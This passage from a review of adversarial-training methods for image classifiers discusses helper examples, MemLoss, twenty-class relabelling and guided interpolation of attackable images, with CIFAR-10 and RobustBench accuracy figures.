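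Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) use the term "helper examples" differently, for images that are perturbed further than in the normal attack and labeled as another class. Training on these images discourages the network from extending the original class too far. The aim is to narrow the gaps between classes, which adversarial training can leave wider than robustness requires. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, describe this aim as keeping the boundaries tighter without losing robustness.

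RobustBench results partly support this. A PreActResNet-18 trained with helper examples has 86.86% natural and 57.09% robust accuracy, while another group's network with the same architecture has 83.53% and 56.66%. Judging by their names in the benchmark, both used extra images from a diffusion model. The two groups may have trained differently in other ways, so helper examples may not explain the whole 3.33-point gap in natural accuracy.

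This approach reflects an almost literal reading of the mixture claim. If an image has moved far enough towards another class, the method no longer requires the model to predict the original label.

Mahdi and colleagues' own method, MemLoss, addresses forgetting by adding adversarial examples from earlier epochs to the TRADES loss, with more weight on those that the current network handles badly. In a small two-dimensional problem, they found that fitting the adversarial examples from epoch 116 moved the decision boundary and caused more errors on those from epoch 115. This conflict between successive attacks on the same images doesn't require the classes to overlap.

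*Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2023) changes the labels instead of the attack. It treats the attacked images of each class as a separate class, so CIFAR-10 has twenty classes, including "cat" and "attacked cat". The network no longer has to fit both kinds of cat into one region, which should allow simpler decision boundaries. The paper reports 95.01% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as ordinary training.

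Giving attacked images their own classes can't resolve a true overlap, because an input that is both a natural truck and an attacked cat still has two labels. The network also still has to tell attacked cats from attacked trucks. The method may relieve a conflict inside the network by no longer requiring natural and attacked images of one class to share a region.

### Running out of examples to attack

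Some of the researchers who developed friendly training later raised the opposite concern. *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls an image attackable if the training attack makes the network misclassify it. The share of attackable images fell throughout standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and fell fastest after the learning rate dropped at epoch 30. Robust accuracy on test images stopped rising at the same point and then declined.

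They conclude that too few images can still be attacked late in training, and that the network needs more such images. Their objection is to standard training, but it applies at least as much to early stopping, which weakens the attack on exactly the images that can still be attacked.

The evidence is only a correlation, and robust overfitting could be causing the shortage of attackable images rather than resulting from it. If a network memorises its training images, attacks on those images will fail more often, and robust accuracy on new images will drop.

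Their remedy is to make new attackable images. They take two images on which the attack fooled the network in the previous epoch, average them pixel by pixel, and give the blend half of each label. About 90% of these blends are attackable, meaning the attack makes the network predict a class that neither original belongs to. Half of each training batch consists of blends.

Adding difficult examples raised a ResNet-18's peak robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.25% to 47.91% and its final robust accuracy from 43.28% to 45.59%. Its final natural accuracy fell from 84.77% to 83.15%. Early stopping had the opposite effect on both robust and natural accuracy.

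Many of the blends lie halfway between two classes, where they should cause problems if the mixture claim is right. Training on them still improved robustness, perhaps because a label split between two classes doesn't train the network to be certain about an image that shows both.
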